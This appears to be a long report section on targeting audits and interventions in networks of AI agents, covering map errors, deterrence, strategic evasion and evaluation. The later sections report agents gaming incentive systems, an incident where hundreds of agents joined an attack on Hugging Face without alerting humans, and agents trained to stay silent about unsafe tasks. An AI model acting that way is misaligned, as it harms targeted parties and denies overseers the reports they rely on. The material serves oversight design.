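Spreading a budget across several systems may not reduce the risk. Suppose that each of four systems has an effect with a standard deviation of 1. Giving each system a quarter of the resources lowers the standard deviation of the outcome to 0.5 if the errors are independent. In the worst case, where the errors are perfectly correlated, it stays at 1, the same as if one system had received everything.

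In an example from Jeong and colleagues, resources given to agent 1 have an average effect of m on both agents' outcomes, while resources given to agent 2 have an average effect of 1. The standard deviations are v for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. The target is 1 for each outcome, and the planner pays a cost of c times the sum of the squared allocations. The planner gives agent 1 at least as much as agent 2 only if v is no higher than

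½[(m − 1) + √(2c(m − 1) + (m + 1)²)]

With m = 2 and c = 10, the threshold is 3.19:

| Standard deviation of agent 1's effect | Agent 1's share of the resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 38% |

Agent 1 loses its lead only when the uncertainty about its effect is considerably larger than the effect itself. If the planner assumed independent errors, agent 1 would lose its lead earlier, at 2.65, because moving some resources to agent 2 would let errors cancel. The threshold also rises with c, reaching 5.22 at c = 40, because a higher cost means smaller allocations, and an allocation's expected benefit grows in proportion to its size while its variance grows with the square of its size. An overseer making small changes can therefore follow average influence more closely than one making large changes.

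The model also helps show which links to measure first. In the worst case, the harm from a little more uncertainty about j's effect on i is proportional to

|x_j| Σ_k v_ik |x_k|

So the priority is links from systems that will receive a lot of money, especially links to systems whose other incoming effects are also uncertain.

In one extension, which resembles the problem of an out-of-date map, a new agent joins a network. The planner knows how errors in the existing agents' effects on each other are correlated, but doesn't know the correlations for effects that involve the new agent. Jeong and colleagues show that there is still a single worst case to plan for.

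### Succeeding with high probability

Planning for the worst case makes sense if one mistake could affect much of the map, such as a wrong default setting copied to every agent. If errors are independent, an overseer can rely on many of them cancelling out. In *Robust Market Interventions*, Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2024) rely on this cancellation to design taxes and subsidies in a large market. They call a policy rule robust if it succeeds with a chosen high probability, such as 95%, whatever the true market is, with only the errors in the data treated as random.

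Their main condition is *significant structure*. The matrix of how each product's price affects demand for the others must have some eigenvalues much larger than the errors, and current sales must partly follow the corresponding eigenvectors. The planner can then identify the market's main patterns without knowing any one link well. With high probability, the right subsidies raise the combined surplus of consumers and firms by about $2 for each $1 spent.

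Choosing targets from an imperfect map is easier in large networks. Suppose the average entry in a symmetric matrix is 0.3 and each entry has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 systems, the main eigenvalue is about 30 and the largest eigenvalue of the errors is about 10. With 10,000 systems, they are about 3,000 and 100.

This approach is better suited to a programme that covers thousands of systems than to a decision about which one to shut down. Reach and intercentrality both use a matrix inverse, and Galeotti and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that such inverses can be extremely sensitive to individual entries. They also show that a planner may have no robust way to raise welfare when a market lacks significant structure.

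Klopp and Noskov (2025), in *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation*, give a limit on how much a planner can lose by using the wrong network to raise welfare. The limit is proportional to the size of the error in the map, measured by its largest absolute eigenvalue, and to

1/(1 − βμ)³

where μ is the larger of the main eigenvalues of the true and recorded networks. For the two-team network, this factor is about 6 at β = 0.1 and 590 at β = 0.2. Actual losses may be far below the limit, but the same mistake can matter much more when spillovers are strong.

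### Redrawing the map

An overseer can test a particular decision without this theory by simulating errors in the map. Martin and Niemeyer showed that simulation can estimate how reliable a ranking is even when nobody knows the true network. If they thought a map lacked 10% of its links, they repeatedly deleted another 10% and measured how much the ranking changed. This works because a second round of errors tends to change the ranking about as much as the first. With 10% errors in real networks, their estimates of the rank correlation were often within 0.03 of the true value. With 30% errors, the estimates remained good for degree and PageRank but were less reliable for other scores.

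To choose a target, the overseer should try to undo the errors instead of repeating them. If the map may lack links, the redraws should add some, so that each redraw is a possible version of the true network:

1. Check a random sample of recorded links to estimate how many are false, and a random sample of unlinked pairs to estimate how many links are missing. Use test runs to find a plausible range for β.
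2. Redraw the map 1,000 times. Each time, pick a value of β, delete some recorded links and add some missing ones at the estimated rates. If several errors would have the same cause, make them occur together.
3. In each redraw, calculate how much harm would remain after acting on each candidate.
4. Record which candidate comes first, and how much more harm the original choice would leave.
5. Average the harm left by each candidate across all the redraws.

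With 1,000 redraws, the share in which a system comes first is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. If harm has no finite total in some redraws, the overseer should count those redraws separately and compare how far each removal raises the limit on β.

### When a changed ranking costs little

Suppose an overseer of the 11 agents can remove one and knows that β is either 0.1 or 0.2. Ballester and colleagues give scores for both values, so two redraws are enough:

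| True β | Harm with no removal | Left without a gateway | Left without the router | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.59 | **16.30** | 16.67 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 91.67 | 51.33 | **50.00** | 1.33 |

The best target again depends on β, but the extra harm from choosing the wrong one of the two is less than 2% of total harm in either case. That extra harm is 11% of the harm the best removal would prevent when β is 0.1, and 3% when β is 0.2. An overseer who can't tell which value is right should remove the router, because doing so leads to at most 0.36 units more harm than the best choice.

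False links are a bigger problem for this network. Suppose that β is 0.2 and exactly one of the 24 recorded links is false, but the overseer doesn't know which. There are only 24 possible networks, so no random draws are necessary:

| False link | Number of such links | Left without the router | Left without a gateway in the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router to gateway | 4 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| Gateway to gateway | 2 | 43.3 | 38.2 |
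| Gateway to inner agent | 12 | 43.3 | 39.3 |
| Inner agent to inner agent | 6 | 43.3 | 40.3 |

The "other team" is the one unaffected by the false link. Its gateways are the best targets in all 24 cases, and the router never comes first. But the router is the best choice if the overseer doesn't know where the false link is. Removing it leaves 44.4 units of harm on average, compared with 44.7 for a gateway picked in advance, which would be in the wrong team half the time. Choosing the system that most often comes first would therefore have been slightly worse than choosing the one that leaves the least harm on average.

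If the overseer could find the false link before choosing, the average would fall to 39.9 units. Forecasts here are also sensitive to map errors, since one false link lowers the expected total, before any removal, from 91.7 to about 74. At β = 0.1, removing a link lowers the total by only about 3%.

### When one missing link is costly

Suppose a company's map lists two suppliers of AI models. Twelve agents use a reseller and eight others go directly to a developer. Each supplier introduces one fault a year, which causes one unit of harm at every agent that depends on that supplier. The company can pay for one audit, which would remove the faults that start at the audited supplier. According to the map, auditing the reseller would prevent 12 units of harm a year and auditing the developer would prevent 8.

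But the reseller's service runs on the developer's model, and nobody recorded that link, so a fault at the developer reaches all 20 agents. By auditing the reseller, the company prevents 12 units when it could have prevented 20.

Random redraws would probably miss this. Deleting recorded links can't reveal a missing one. The 22 systems have 442 possible one-way links that are not on the map, so a redraw that added one at random would have a 1 in 442 chance of picking the right one. The overseer needs to add likely hidden links deliberately, starting with each supplier's own suppliers.

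If the reseller depends on the developer with probability q, auditing the developer prevents 8 + 12q units on average. This exceeds the 12 units prevented by auditing the reseller when q is above one-third. At q = 0.3, the overseer should therefore audit the reseller if it can't find out whether the dependency exists. But if the overseer can ask the reseller first and get a truthful answer, it can choose the audit that prevents more, which raises the expected benefit by a fifth, from 12 to 14.4 units.

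### Whether to trust the ranking, spread the budget or fix the map

An overseer can trust the ranking if the original target leaves little more harm, on average, than the best target in each redrawn map, even if it rarely ranks first. The redrawn maps must include likely hidden suppliers. Otherwise, the difference may be small only because the test left out the cases where the original target leaves much more harm.

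Spreading a patching budget makes sense when different redraws of the map favour different systems and no small check would settle which redraw is right. Suppose one agent has a reach of 6 and another a reach of 1, but the overseer can't tell which is which. If the budget needed rises with the square of the repair, spending a budget of 1 on one agent prevents 3.5 units of harm on average, while splitting it equally prevents 4.95 for certain. If every unit of repair takes the same amount of budget, both plans prevent 3.5 on average, but spending everything on one agent risks preventing only 1. Spreading gives much less protection when a single mistake could affect every candidate.

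Removals are harder to spread, so checking the map is more valuable before a shutdown. The overseer should first check the facts that could change the decision most. In the network with one false link, checking the router's four links would lower expected harm by 1.3 units, or about 0.33 per link. Finding the false link among all 24 would lower it by 4.5 units, but only about 0.19 per link. If one unit of harm costs $1,000, checking the router's links is worth up to about $1,300. The earlier limit on what a map may cost still applies.

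If total harm is infinite in some redraws, the overseer should measure β more accurately before relying on any forecast. As the map ages, the overseer can rerun the test with a higher error rate and update the map when the expected loss exceeds the cost of updating it.

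## How the overseen respond to targeting

The calculations so far assume that each system's behaviour is fixed. But once owners know which systems the overseer watches, they may move risky work elsewhere, spend more or less on safety, find new suppliers, or give misleading answers about their connections. AI agents can also respond if training rewards them for it.

### Audits that owners can predict

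Suppose an owner gains g by skipping a safety test. The overseer audits the system with probability a, an audit finds a skipped test with probability d, and the owner then pays a penalty F. Skipping the test costs the owner adF on average, so the owner will do the test if

a > g/(dF)

If skipping tests gains $9,000, the penalty is $50,000 and audits find 80% of skipped tests, the overseer has to audit the system with a probability above 22.5% for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

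Suppose the overseer can run four audits a month for 20 systems with different owners. Four of the systems are hubs with a reach of 5, and the other 16 have a reach of 1. Each skipped test adds one unit to that system's own risk.

| Schedule | Chance of an audit | Who skips the test | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of hubs | 100% for hubs, 0% for others | All 16 others | 16 |
| Equal random audits | 20% for every system | Everyone | 36 |
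| Weighted random audits | 25% for the hubs and 12 others, 0% for the rest | Four others | **4** |

Auditing a fixed list of systems wastes audits, because a 25% chance of an audit deters a hub's owner as well as a certain audit does. Spreading audits equally across all systems makes each audit too unlikely to deter anyone. A system's reach doesn't affect how often the overseer must audit it, but the overseer can use reach to decide which systems to cover first when there aren't enough audits for all of them.

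The overseer should announce the probabilities and keep secret only which systems it will audit this month. If the 16 smaller owners didn't know which 12 were on the schedule, each would expect an 18.75% chance of an audit, and all of them would skip the test. A higher penalty can also make up for a small budget. A $60,000 penalty lowers the threshold to 18.75%, and equal random audits then deter everyone.

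An owner with several systems may be able to move a risky task to the one least likely to be audited. The overseer can counter this by selecting tasks at random instead of systems, so that a task has the same chance of being audited wherever it runs.

Deterrence also requires the overseer to keep auditing even when everyone complies. Suppose an audit costs $500 and finding a skipped test is worth $5,000 to the overseer. An overseer who makes a new decision each month will audit only if at least 12.5% of systems skip the test, so owners will keep skipping it at about that rate. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The overseer does better by committing to an audit probability in advance.

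Penalties deter owners, but they affect an AI agent only if they change its training or what it can do. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) found in 240 trials with two language models that wording the prompt around incentives had no detectable effect on the models' task success rate. The trials didn't measure compliance, but they are a reason to doubt that a warning in the prompt would deter an agent. Su also simulated agents designed to respond to incentives. When their resources were tied to checked results, the rate at which they gamed the system fell from 33.3% to 11.5%.

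### Too little protection, or too much

How much an owner spends on safety can depend on what other owners spend. Suppose ten firms run agents that share a data store. Each year, a firm without protection has a 20% chance of a serious fault of its own and a 10% chance of passing a fault to each of the other firms. A firm loses $1 million if at least one fault affects it. Protection costs $100,000 a year and prevents faults that start at the firm, but not those passed on by other firms.

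If the other nine firms have protection, buying it saves a firm 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. If none of them has it, there is a 61% chance that the firm will receive a fault anyway. Protection then saves only

0.2 × 0.9⁹ × $1,000,000 ≈ $77,000

which is less than it costs. The firms can therefore get stuck without protection, each expecting to lose about $690,000 a year, when they could all be safe for $100,000 each.

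Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, found that over a wide range of costs and risks, identical agents either all invest in protection or none do. They started from airline security and compared it with computer security, vaccination and other problems. They examined remedies including insurance, liability, fines, subsidies and third-party inspections.

An overseer may not have to pay for everyone. In the example, protection is worth buying for any firm with at most six unprotected neighbours. If the overseer persuades three of the ten firms to buy it, the other seven will follow, and the first three will then want to keep it. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group that can tip the others is also the cheapest.

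If protection also blocks faults from outside, as a monitor on incoming messages might, one firm's protection makes its neighbours safer and gives them less reason to buy their own. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar analyse this case in *Network security and contagion* (2016). In a 2013 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues use a network of one hub and four leaves to show that some owners may spend too much because another spends too little.

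A simplified version of their example has one attack a year, which hits one of the five systems at random and spreads to every unprotected system it can reach. An infection costs its owner 1, and complete protection costs 0.3. There are two stable outcomes:

| Who buys protection | Spending | Expected infections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | 0.3 | 0.8 | **1.1** |
| All four leaves | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

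In the second outcome, the hub's owner faces only a 20% chance of infection and won't pay 0.3 to avoid it. Each leaf's owner would face a 40% chance without protection, so all four keep paying. An overseer who looked only at infections would prefer this outcome, although it costs more overall. Requiring the hub to be protected would avoid the extra cost, because the leaves' owners would no longer find protection worth paying for.

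Acemoglu and colleagues prove in the draft that owners still underinvest in protection when they all have the same position in the network and spend the same amount. Owners also underinvest in networks without loops if the cost of protection rises steeply enough.

Deliberate attackers give owners another reason to overspend. Suppose two firms have equal protection, and an attacker will cause a $1 million loss at whichever has less, choosing at random if they have the same. Spending $300,000 on extra protection lowers a firm's expected loss by $500,000 whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Together they spend $600,000, and the attacker still causes the same loss. Acemoglu and colleagues show that diverting attacks to others in this way can lead to too much investment. In *Protecting shared information in networks*, de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) also question the presumption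 that firms underinvest when attackers choose the least protected target. An overseer should therefore subsidise measures that reduce losses across all firms, such as fixing a flaw in shared software, before measures that only make one firm a harder target than another.

### Links that form again

Removing a system may do little good if its neighbours find another way to connect. In the network of 11 agents at β = 0.2, removing the router cuts total harm from 91.67 units to 50 if the two teams stay disconnected. If a gateway in one team then links directly to a gateway in the other, harm rises to 65. If the remaining two gateways also link to each other, it rises to 90, almost as high as before the router was removed.

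Removing a gateway leaves 51.33 units, only slightly more than removing the router does. It also keeps the teams connected, so the remaining agents have less reason to form new links. An overseer who expects the teams to reconnect should choose the gateway.

Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, work out what a planner should subsidise when agents choose their own links. The planner wants more of some activity, such as research, and each agent's activity makes its neighbours' activity more productive. The planner can pay agents for the activity, for links, or for both. In the main model, agent i's investment in a link with agent j is

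(βa_i a_j + s + σ)/f

Here a_i and a_j are the two agents' activity, s is the link's value to an agent apart from that activity, σ is the planner's subsidy for the link, and f measures how fast the cost of investing in the link rises. If the planner subsidizes activity, a_i and a_j increase, which strengthens the link even if σ is zero.

Dasaratha and Shah compare a small increase in a link subsidy with the increases in the two agents' activity subsidies that would have the same effect on everyone's activity. The link subsidy costs more by an amount proportional to s plus any subsidies already paid for that link. If s is zero or positive, paying for the link is never cheaper, so a planner should pay only for activity. If s is negative, a first small link subsidy is cheaper, so a planner who pays two connected agents for their activity should also pay for their link.

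The result holds however expensive links are to form, but it depends on agents considering the activity when they choose links. If they choose links for unrelated reasons, and spillovers are almost strong enough to make activity grow without limit, the best plan spends only on links.

An overseer could fund safety testing that becomes more useful when firms share results. Two firms that already exchange data for business reasons would probably share more if each did more testing, so the overseer should pay for the tests. If the firms are rivals that would rather not deal with each other, the overseer may also need to subsidize the reporting channel.

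Dasaratha and Shah don't study bans or harmful spillovers, so applying their results to rules on who may connect to whom requires some extrapolation. If agents value a link for its own sake, they will try to replace it after a ban, and the overseer will have to keep spending its budget on enforcement. Lowering each system's own risk helps no matter which links the agents form. A ban is easier to maintain when the link has little value to its users, or when the overseer controls the settings and agents can't create links themselves. If two teams need to exchange work, the overseer could require them to use a monitored router.

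### Getting truthful answers about the network

Owners often know their links better than the overseer does, but a supplier that declares many customers may move up the audit list, which gives it a reason to hide some. By the same deterrence formula, if declaring a link adds $300 a year to an owner's expected audit costs and the penalty for hiding one is $10,000, the overseer needs more than a 3% chance each year of discovering a hidden link to deter hiding. Asking customers as well as suppliers raises that chance, unless the customers also benefit from hiding the link.

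*Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) offers a way to decide whose answers to use when agents report on which members of their group need help. Agents have no reason to lie if their reports can't change the outcome for themselves or their friends. When deciding whether to audit a supplier, an overseer could therefore ignore what that supplier and its business partners say.

*Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) gives a stricter condition. In its model, a planner wants to give a good to whoever values it most, and agents know the valuations only of those they are connected to. The planner can guarantee the right choice, whatever the agents believe about each other, only if at least two agents are connected to everyone. The planner can then check those two against each other. Few firms are connected to everyone, but an overseer may have two independent records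 that cover every system, such as payments and logins.

*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) considers agents who misreport their costs. A planner sets one price per activity for all agents and needs to know their costs to set it well. In each round, the planner picks a random agent, follows two short random walks through its neighbours, and adjusts the prices using reports from that agent and the agents where the walks end.

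The first agent could gain by misreporting, but whether it should overstate or understate its costs depends on its position in the network, which it doesn't know. The planner exploits this uncertainty by showing the agent several summaries of the walks, only one of which is genuine. If the false summaries are well chosen, an agent that judges each possible report by its worst outcome does best by reporting its costs truthfully, or very nearly so.

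The researchers simulated this with 1,000 agents. The table shows their results for the setting in which agents' costs differed least:

| What the agent sees | Truthful reports | Price error, weak spillovers | Price error, stronger spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 0% | 22.2% | 8.6% |
| Random decoys | 59% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Designed decoys | 100% | 0.2% | 8.9% |

With stronger spillovers, designed decoys made every report truthful but didn't make the price more accurate, because the random walks gave noisier estimates. The decoys still helped when costs varied more, and at the highest variation tested they cut the error under these spillovers from 51.7% to 11.6%.

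The researchers programmed the simulated agents to judge reports by the worst outcome, so the 100% figure confirms the theory but doesn't show how real owners would behave. Optimistic owners might still misreport. For owners who simply maximise profit, the researchers propose payments that align the owners' interests with the planner's.

The proposed safeguard against malicious agents is an audit committee, chosen by running many random walks and taking the agents where they end. The committee compares an agent's report with its observed activity, and the planner rejects the report if the average mismatch is too large. Making the committee four times as large halves the error that can get through, provided that its members don't collude. These safeguards cover false reports about costs, but the method also relies on how many links each agent has, which an overseer would have to verify separately.

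### Agents that can report unsafe work

Agents that work together may see a problem before any auditor does and still not report it. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents running on OpenAI models used an unintended message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In the transcripts that the evaluation group METR reviewed, no agent tried to alert a human.

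Casheekar and Tangirala study how audits could teach agents to report unsafe tasks. In their game, each unsafe task has several witnesses, and any one of them can stop it by reporting it. The team earns a reward for every task it completes, so a report deprives every member of that reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent. The agents are small neural networks that have already learned to stay silent.

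A penalty large enough to make reporting the better choice may still fail to teach it. Let B be the total reward from unsafe tasks, D the total expected cost of silence, mainly fines, k the number of witnesses per task, and p the probability that each agent stays silent. If all agents share one policy but act independently, the team's expected reward is

Bp^k − Dp

With B = 1 and D = 1.5, complete reporting earns more than complete silence (0 versus −0.5). But training changes behaviour in small steps. If each task has four witnesses (k = 4) and p falls from 1 to 0.99, the team loses 0.039 in rewards and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes the agents back towards silence. They learn to report only if p starts below about 0.72 or if D is greater than kB, which is 4 here.

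To remedy this, the designer puts the witnesses of each task in different groups and trains each group separately. The auditor then concentrates on one group until that group does better by reporting than by staying silent, whatever the other groups do. Once it reports, no one gains by staying silent about the tasks it can see, so the next group needs fewer audits.

Casheekar and Tangirala compared audit schedules with the same budget on 24 networks of 64 agents, with 192 training runs per schedule:

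| How the auditor sets the probabilities | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The same for every agent | 99.98% |
| To make joint silence costly for any set of agents | 99.62% |
| To win over one group after another | **57.41%** |

Even under the best schedule, agents completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones in only 22 of 192 runs. A larger budget can make up for poor placement. On an earlier set of 24 networks, equal audits with eight times the budget cut unsafe completions to 9.3%.

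On those earlier networks, the group-by-group schedule left 40 to 51 of the 64 agents with no audits. This can work in the game because an audited witness can stop a task on behalf of the others. Leaving agents unaudited would be risky where they can do harm without a witness.

Another remedy was to have all the agents follow a single random draw, so that they reported or stayed silent together. It met both targets in all 48 runs on the earlier networks, without a larger budget. But because all the agents act the same way, it is suitable only when every task is unsafe or every task is legitimate.

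The group-by-group method depends on knowing who can see what. To test this, Casheekar and Tangirala gave some tasks the wrong witnesses before designing the groups and the audits:

| Tasks with the wrong witnesses | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| 10% | 66.5% |
| 25% | 65.2% |

On the same networks, equal audits left 99.95% of unsafe tasks running even with correct groups, so the faulty map was still worth using. The map's errors were random, but an owner trying to avoid audits would choose which links to hide. The overseer should verify the first group's links most carefully, because the audits planned for every later group assume that the first group is reporting.

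## Testing whether the targeting worked

An overseer who has paid for a map and an audit schedule needs to know whether they prevent more harm than a simpler rule would. The best evidence on removing key players comes from research on crime.

### Simulated removals in a US school

*Who is the Key Player?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied 173 students at one school. The students named their friends and reported how often they smoked, drank, skipped school and so on. Friends may behave alike because they influence each other, or because similar students become friends. To separate the two, the researchers predicted friendships from grade, age, gender and race, then used the characteristics of the predicted friends to isolate the effect of actual friends. They estimated that one more unit of delinquency by a friend raises a student's own by about 0.09 units.

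They then simulated the removal of each student 1,000 times, letting the others form new friendships. Removing the key player cut total delinquency by 7.41%, compared with 1.48% for the most delinquent student and 1.30% for a random one. Keeping friendships fixed gave nearly the same ranking of students, but changing how peer influence was estimated made more difference. Using a standard method that ignores how students choose friends identified a target whose removal cut delinquency by only 4.36%.

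No student left the school, so these figures show what the model implies and can't confirm that the model is right.

### What happened when Swedish offenders disappeared

Lindquist and Zenou (2014), in *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, compared predictions with later events. They used Swedish police records of who was suspected of committing crimes together to link 15,205 people in 2000–2002, counted each person's convictions, and looked at the same networks in 2003–2005.

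The researchers measured peer effects partly through partners of partners. Suppose Ben has committed crimes with Anna and with Carl, but Anna and Carl have never committed one together. Carl's age or schooling should then affect Anna's crimes only through Ben, so the part of Ben's crime predicted by Carl's characteristics can be used to estimate Ben's influence on Anna. This works only if people don't choose partners for unrecorded reasons that also affect crime. As a check, they replaced the real links with false ones between similar people, and the estimated effect fell to almost zero.

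The estimated peer effect was 0.17, which corresponds to β in the harm equation. With one partner each, people commit 1/(1 − 0.167) = 1.2 times as many crimes as they would alone. With three partners each, they commit 1/(1 − 3 × 0.167) = 2 times as many. The researchers left out 37 networks, which held 14% of the people, because spillovers in them were too strong for the model to give a finite total.

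They counted people as removed if they did not reappear as co-offenders in the second period. The table shows how much better the key player's removal did than another person's, in networks where the two were different people:

| Person removed instead of the key player | Predicted gain from choosing the key player | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most active offender | 13% | 2.43% |
| Random offender | 14% | 6.41% |
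| Highest betweenness | 7% | 7.33% |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | 4% | 17.78% |

The observed gain from removing the key player instead of the most active offender was less than a fifth of the prediction. Across all networks, including those where the key player was also the most active offender, it was 1.59%. Lindquist and Zenou suggest that offenders formed new links or took over opportunities that the most active person left behind. The model also greatly underestimated the gain over eigenvector centrality, so it was not a reliable way to predict which simpler rule would come closest to targeting the key player.

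Even the observed gains are weak evidence of cause and effect. A "removed" person might have died, gone to prison, given up crime, started offending alone or avoided detection. If a whole network broke up for some other reason, its key player would disappear along with everyone else, and the removal would look effective. Results for people known to have died, emigrated or received long prison sentences were similar but much less precise.

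### Deaths as a natural experiment

*Spillovers in Criminal Networks* (Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 2014 study and uses data on 649 deaths among Swedish co-offenders. It excludes deaths from assault, because a gang conflict could cause both a death and later crimes. In the year after a death, suspected offences fell by 47% among the dead person's direct partners, 15% among people two steps away and 8% among people three steps away. Among people who experienced only one such death, the effect at three steps was close to zero. Survivors did not fully replace the partners they had lost.

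The death of someone with many direct links lowered the network's total by 3.88 suspected offences a month, including the dead person's own crimes. The death of a highly active offender lowered it by 2.51, and the death of someone with high eigenvector centrality lowered it by 2.48. Counting direct links probably worked well because spillovers faded quickly with distance.

This is the strongest evidence here that an offender's position matters, but the study did not test intercentrality. The gap between 3.88 and 2.51 could be due to chance, as the standard errors are 0.83 and 0.60. Network size may also explain part of the gap. "Many links" meant more than the median in the person's own network, which is impossible in a network of two, so these deaths occurred in larger networks, which had more crime to reduce.

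### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing patched systems with unpatched ones understates a patch's effect if the patch also reduces harm at the unpatched systems. In the firm with five agents, patching agent A lowers recorded harm by 1 unit at A and by half a unit at each of the other four, a total of 3 units. An overseer who uses the other four as a control group will subtract their average improvement from A's and credit the patch with only half a unit.

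The Swedish data would have led to the same kind of error. After a death, direct partners committed 0.277 fewer offences per month, and people two steps away committed 0.100 fewer. Using the more distant group as controls would have hidden more than a third of the effect on direct partners.

Spillovers can also make a useless policy look good. If an owner moves ten faults from an audited system to an unaudited one, the audited system has ten fewer faults and the other has ten more. Comparing the two then suggests that the policy prevented 20 faults, although the total hasn't changed.

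Comparing the whole network before and after avoids this problem, but overseers tend to act after a bad month, when incidents would probably fall anyway. Suppose 100 agents each average two incidents a month, with random variation. The ten with the most incidents in one month will average almost five that month and about two the next, even if nobody intervenes. A model update or a change in workload during the same month would make the comparison even harder to interpret.

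### Assigning whole groups at random

If a company runs many separate copies of a group of agents, it can randomly assign some copies to the targeting rule and the rest to a simpler one. It then compares total harm per copy, which includes spillovers within each copy. This works only if the copies share nothing that could carry effects between them, such as a data store or a team of reviewers.

The sample size is the number of copies, not the number of agents in them. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (Chin, Eckles and Ugander, 2020) makes this point about a health experiment in Honduras with 5,773 people in 32 villages. Because people in a village influence each other, the experiment may have had an effective sample of only 32.

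In the five-agent firm, patching A leaves 4 units of harm a week, and patching a random agent leaves 5.6 on average. If the standard deviation of harm between copies under the same rule is 2, the company needs about 25 copies per rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring each copy before the test and comparing the changes in harm would lower that number if some copies are always worse than others.

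### Choosing targets with known probabilities

An overseer can learn about several rules from one experiment by choosing targets partly at random and recording the probability of each choice. Chin and colleagues show how to weight the results. For each group, the weight is

probability of the chosen targets under the rule being judged / their probability under the rule in use

The average of the weighted outcomes estimates what would have happened under the other rule.

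Suppose that for each of 100 copies of the five-agent firm, the overseer tosses a coin. On heads, the overseer patches A, and on tails, one of the five agents at random. A therefore has a 60% chance of a patch and every other agent has a 10% chance. If 60 copies receive a patch at A and end with 4 units of harm, while 40 receive one elsewhere and end with 6, the estimates are:

| Rule being judged | Weight if A was patched | Weight if another agent was patched | Estimated harm per copy |
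|---|---|---|---|
| Always patch A | 1.67 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Patch a random agent | 0.33 | 2 | 5.6 |

Every copy, including those where the coin came up heads, helps estimate the result of random patching. In some of the simulations by Chin and colleagues, this kind of weighting had the same effect as making the sample more than four times as large.

The method works only if every choice the other rule might make had some chance of occurring. An overseer who always patches A will never learn what patching B would have done. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farming experiment in 200 villages in Malawi that used four fixed ways of choosing whom to train. Each village had at most four possible sets of trainees, so the data can't show how choosing trainees at random would have performed.

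Very small probabilities are also a problem. If an overseer picks five of 50 systems at random, any particular set of five has about a 1 in 2.1 million chance of being picked, so random selection alone will almost never produce the set on a targeting list. Mixing the targeting rule with random selection, as in the coin toss, avoids this.

### A test to run alongside ordinary audits

Companies without many separate copies can still reserve a fixed share of their audits for runs chosen at random. Apart from deterring owners who might otherwise predict the audits, these runs show what the targeting rule misses. The test has five steps:

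1. Reserve a share of the audits, such as 15%, and keep it fixed even when targeted audits are finding more faults.
2. After agents finish their work, but before anyone uses it, draw the random sample from all runs, including those that the targeting rule covers.
3. Don't tell auditors which runs are random, because they may look harder at the targeted ones.
4. Use the random sample to estimate the number of faults in each part of the network.
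5. Compare the targeting rule with uniform audits and with audits based on own risk alone, giving each the same budget.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month. The overseer doesn't know the true fault rates, which are:

| Agents | Runs | Fault rate | Faults | Reach | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| One error-prone agent | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 1 | 300 |
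| All others | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 | 1 | 400 |

The company can pay for 2,000 audits a month, and each audit catches any fault in the run before it spreads. The rules would then perform as follows:

| Rule | Faults found | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform audits | 16 | 24 |
| Own risk alone (all audits on the error-prone agent) | 60 | 60 |
| Own risk times reach (all audits on hubs) | 20 | 100 |
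| Hubs, with 300 of the audits random | 19 | 89 |

Ranking systems by their own risk finds three times as many faults as ranking them by their own risk times their reach, but prevents 40% less harm. The overseer should therefore compare rules by harm prevented, not faults found. Each rule must also get the same number of audits, as in the comparison of BRA-Audit with random placement. Otherwise, a rule could seem better targeted only because it had a larger budget.

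The random share reduces the amount of harm prevented by about 11%, but a year of random audits should find about 29 faults, about 25 of them outside the hubs. From these, the overseer can estimate that the targeted audits never reach about 700 faults a month. One month is too short to make this estimate, because the month's 300 random audits find only two or three faults on average.

Sampling the three groups equally would give better estimates for the hubs. With 100 random audits per group each month, the overseer would expect to find 12 hub faults in a year instead of about four. To estimate the company's overall fault rate, the overseer would weight each group's rate by its number of runs.

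The reach of 5 comes from the map, and the random audits don't check it. If the hubs' true reach were below 3, auditing the error-prone agent would prevent more harm. To test this, the overseer can plant marked errors or randomly assign rules to separate copies.

### How many random audits are enough

If a share p of runs contains a fault, the chance that n random audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the overseer needs

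n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a fault rate of 1%, that comes to 299 audits. The number is about the same for 10,000 runs as for ten million. If an audit catches only 80% of the faults it examines, p is the fault rate times 0.8:

| Fault rate | Audits needed if each catches every fault | Audits needed if each catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

With 2,000 audits a month, a 15% random share is enough to detect, every month, a 1% fault rate. With 400 audits a month, the same share would take five months.

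Even if 299 complete audits find no faults, there could still be almost 1,000 among 100,000 runs. Estimating a 1% fault rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 audits. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new policy has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 4,700 audits before the change and 4,700 after.

The runs should come from as many agents as possible. Suppose one agent in 100 fails on every run and the others never fail. Ten runs from each of 30 agents have only a 26% chance of including the failing agent, while 299 runs drawn from the whole company have a 95% chance.

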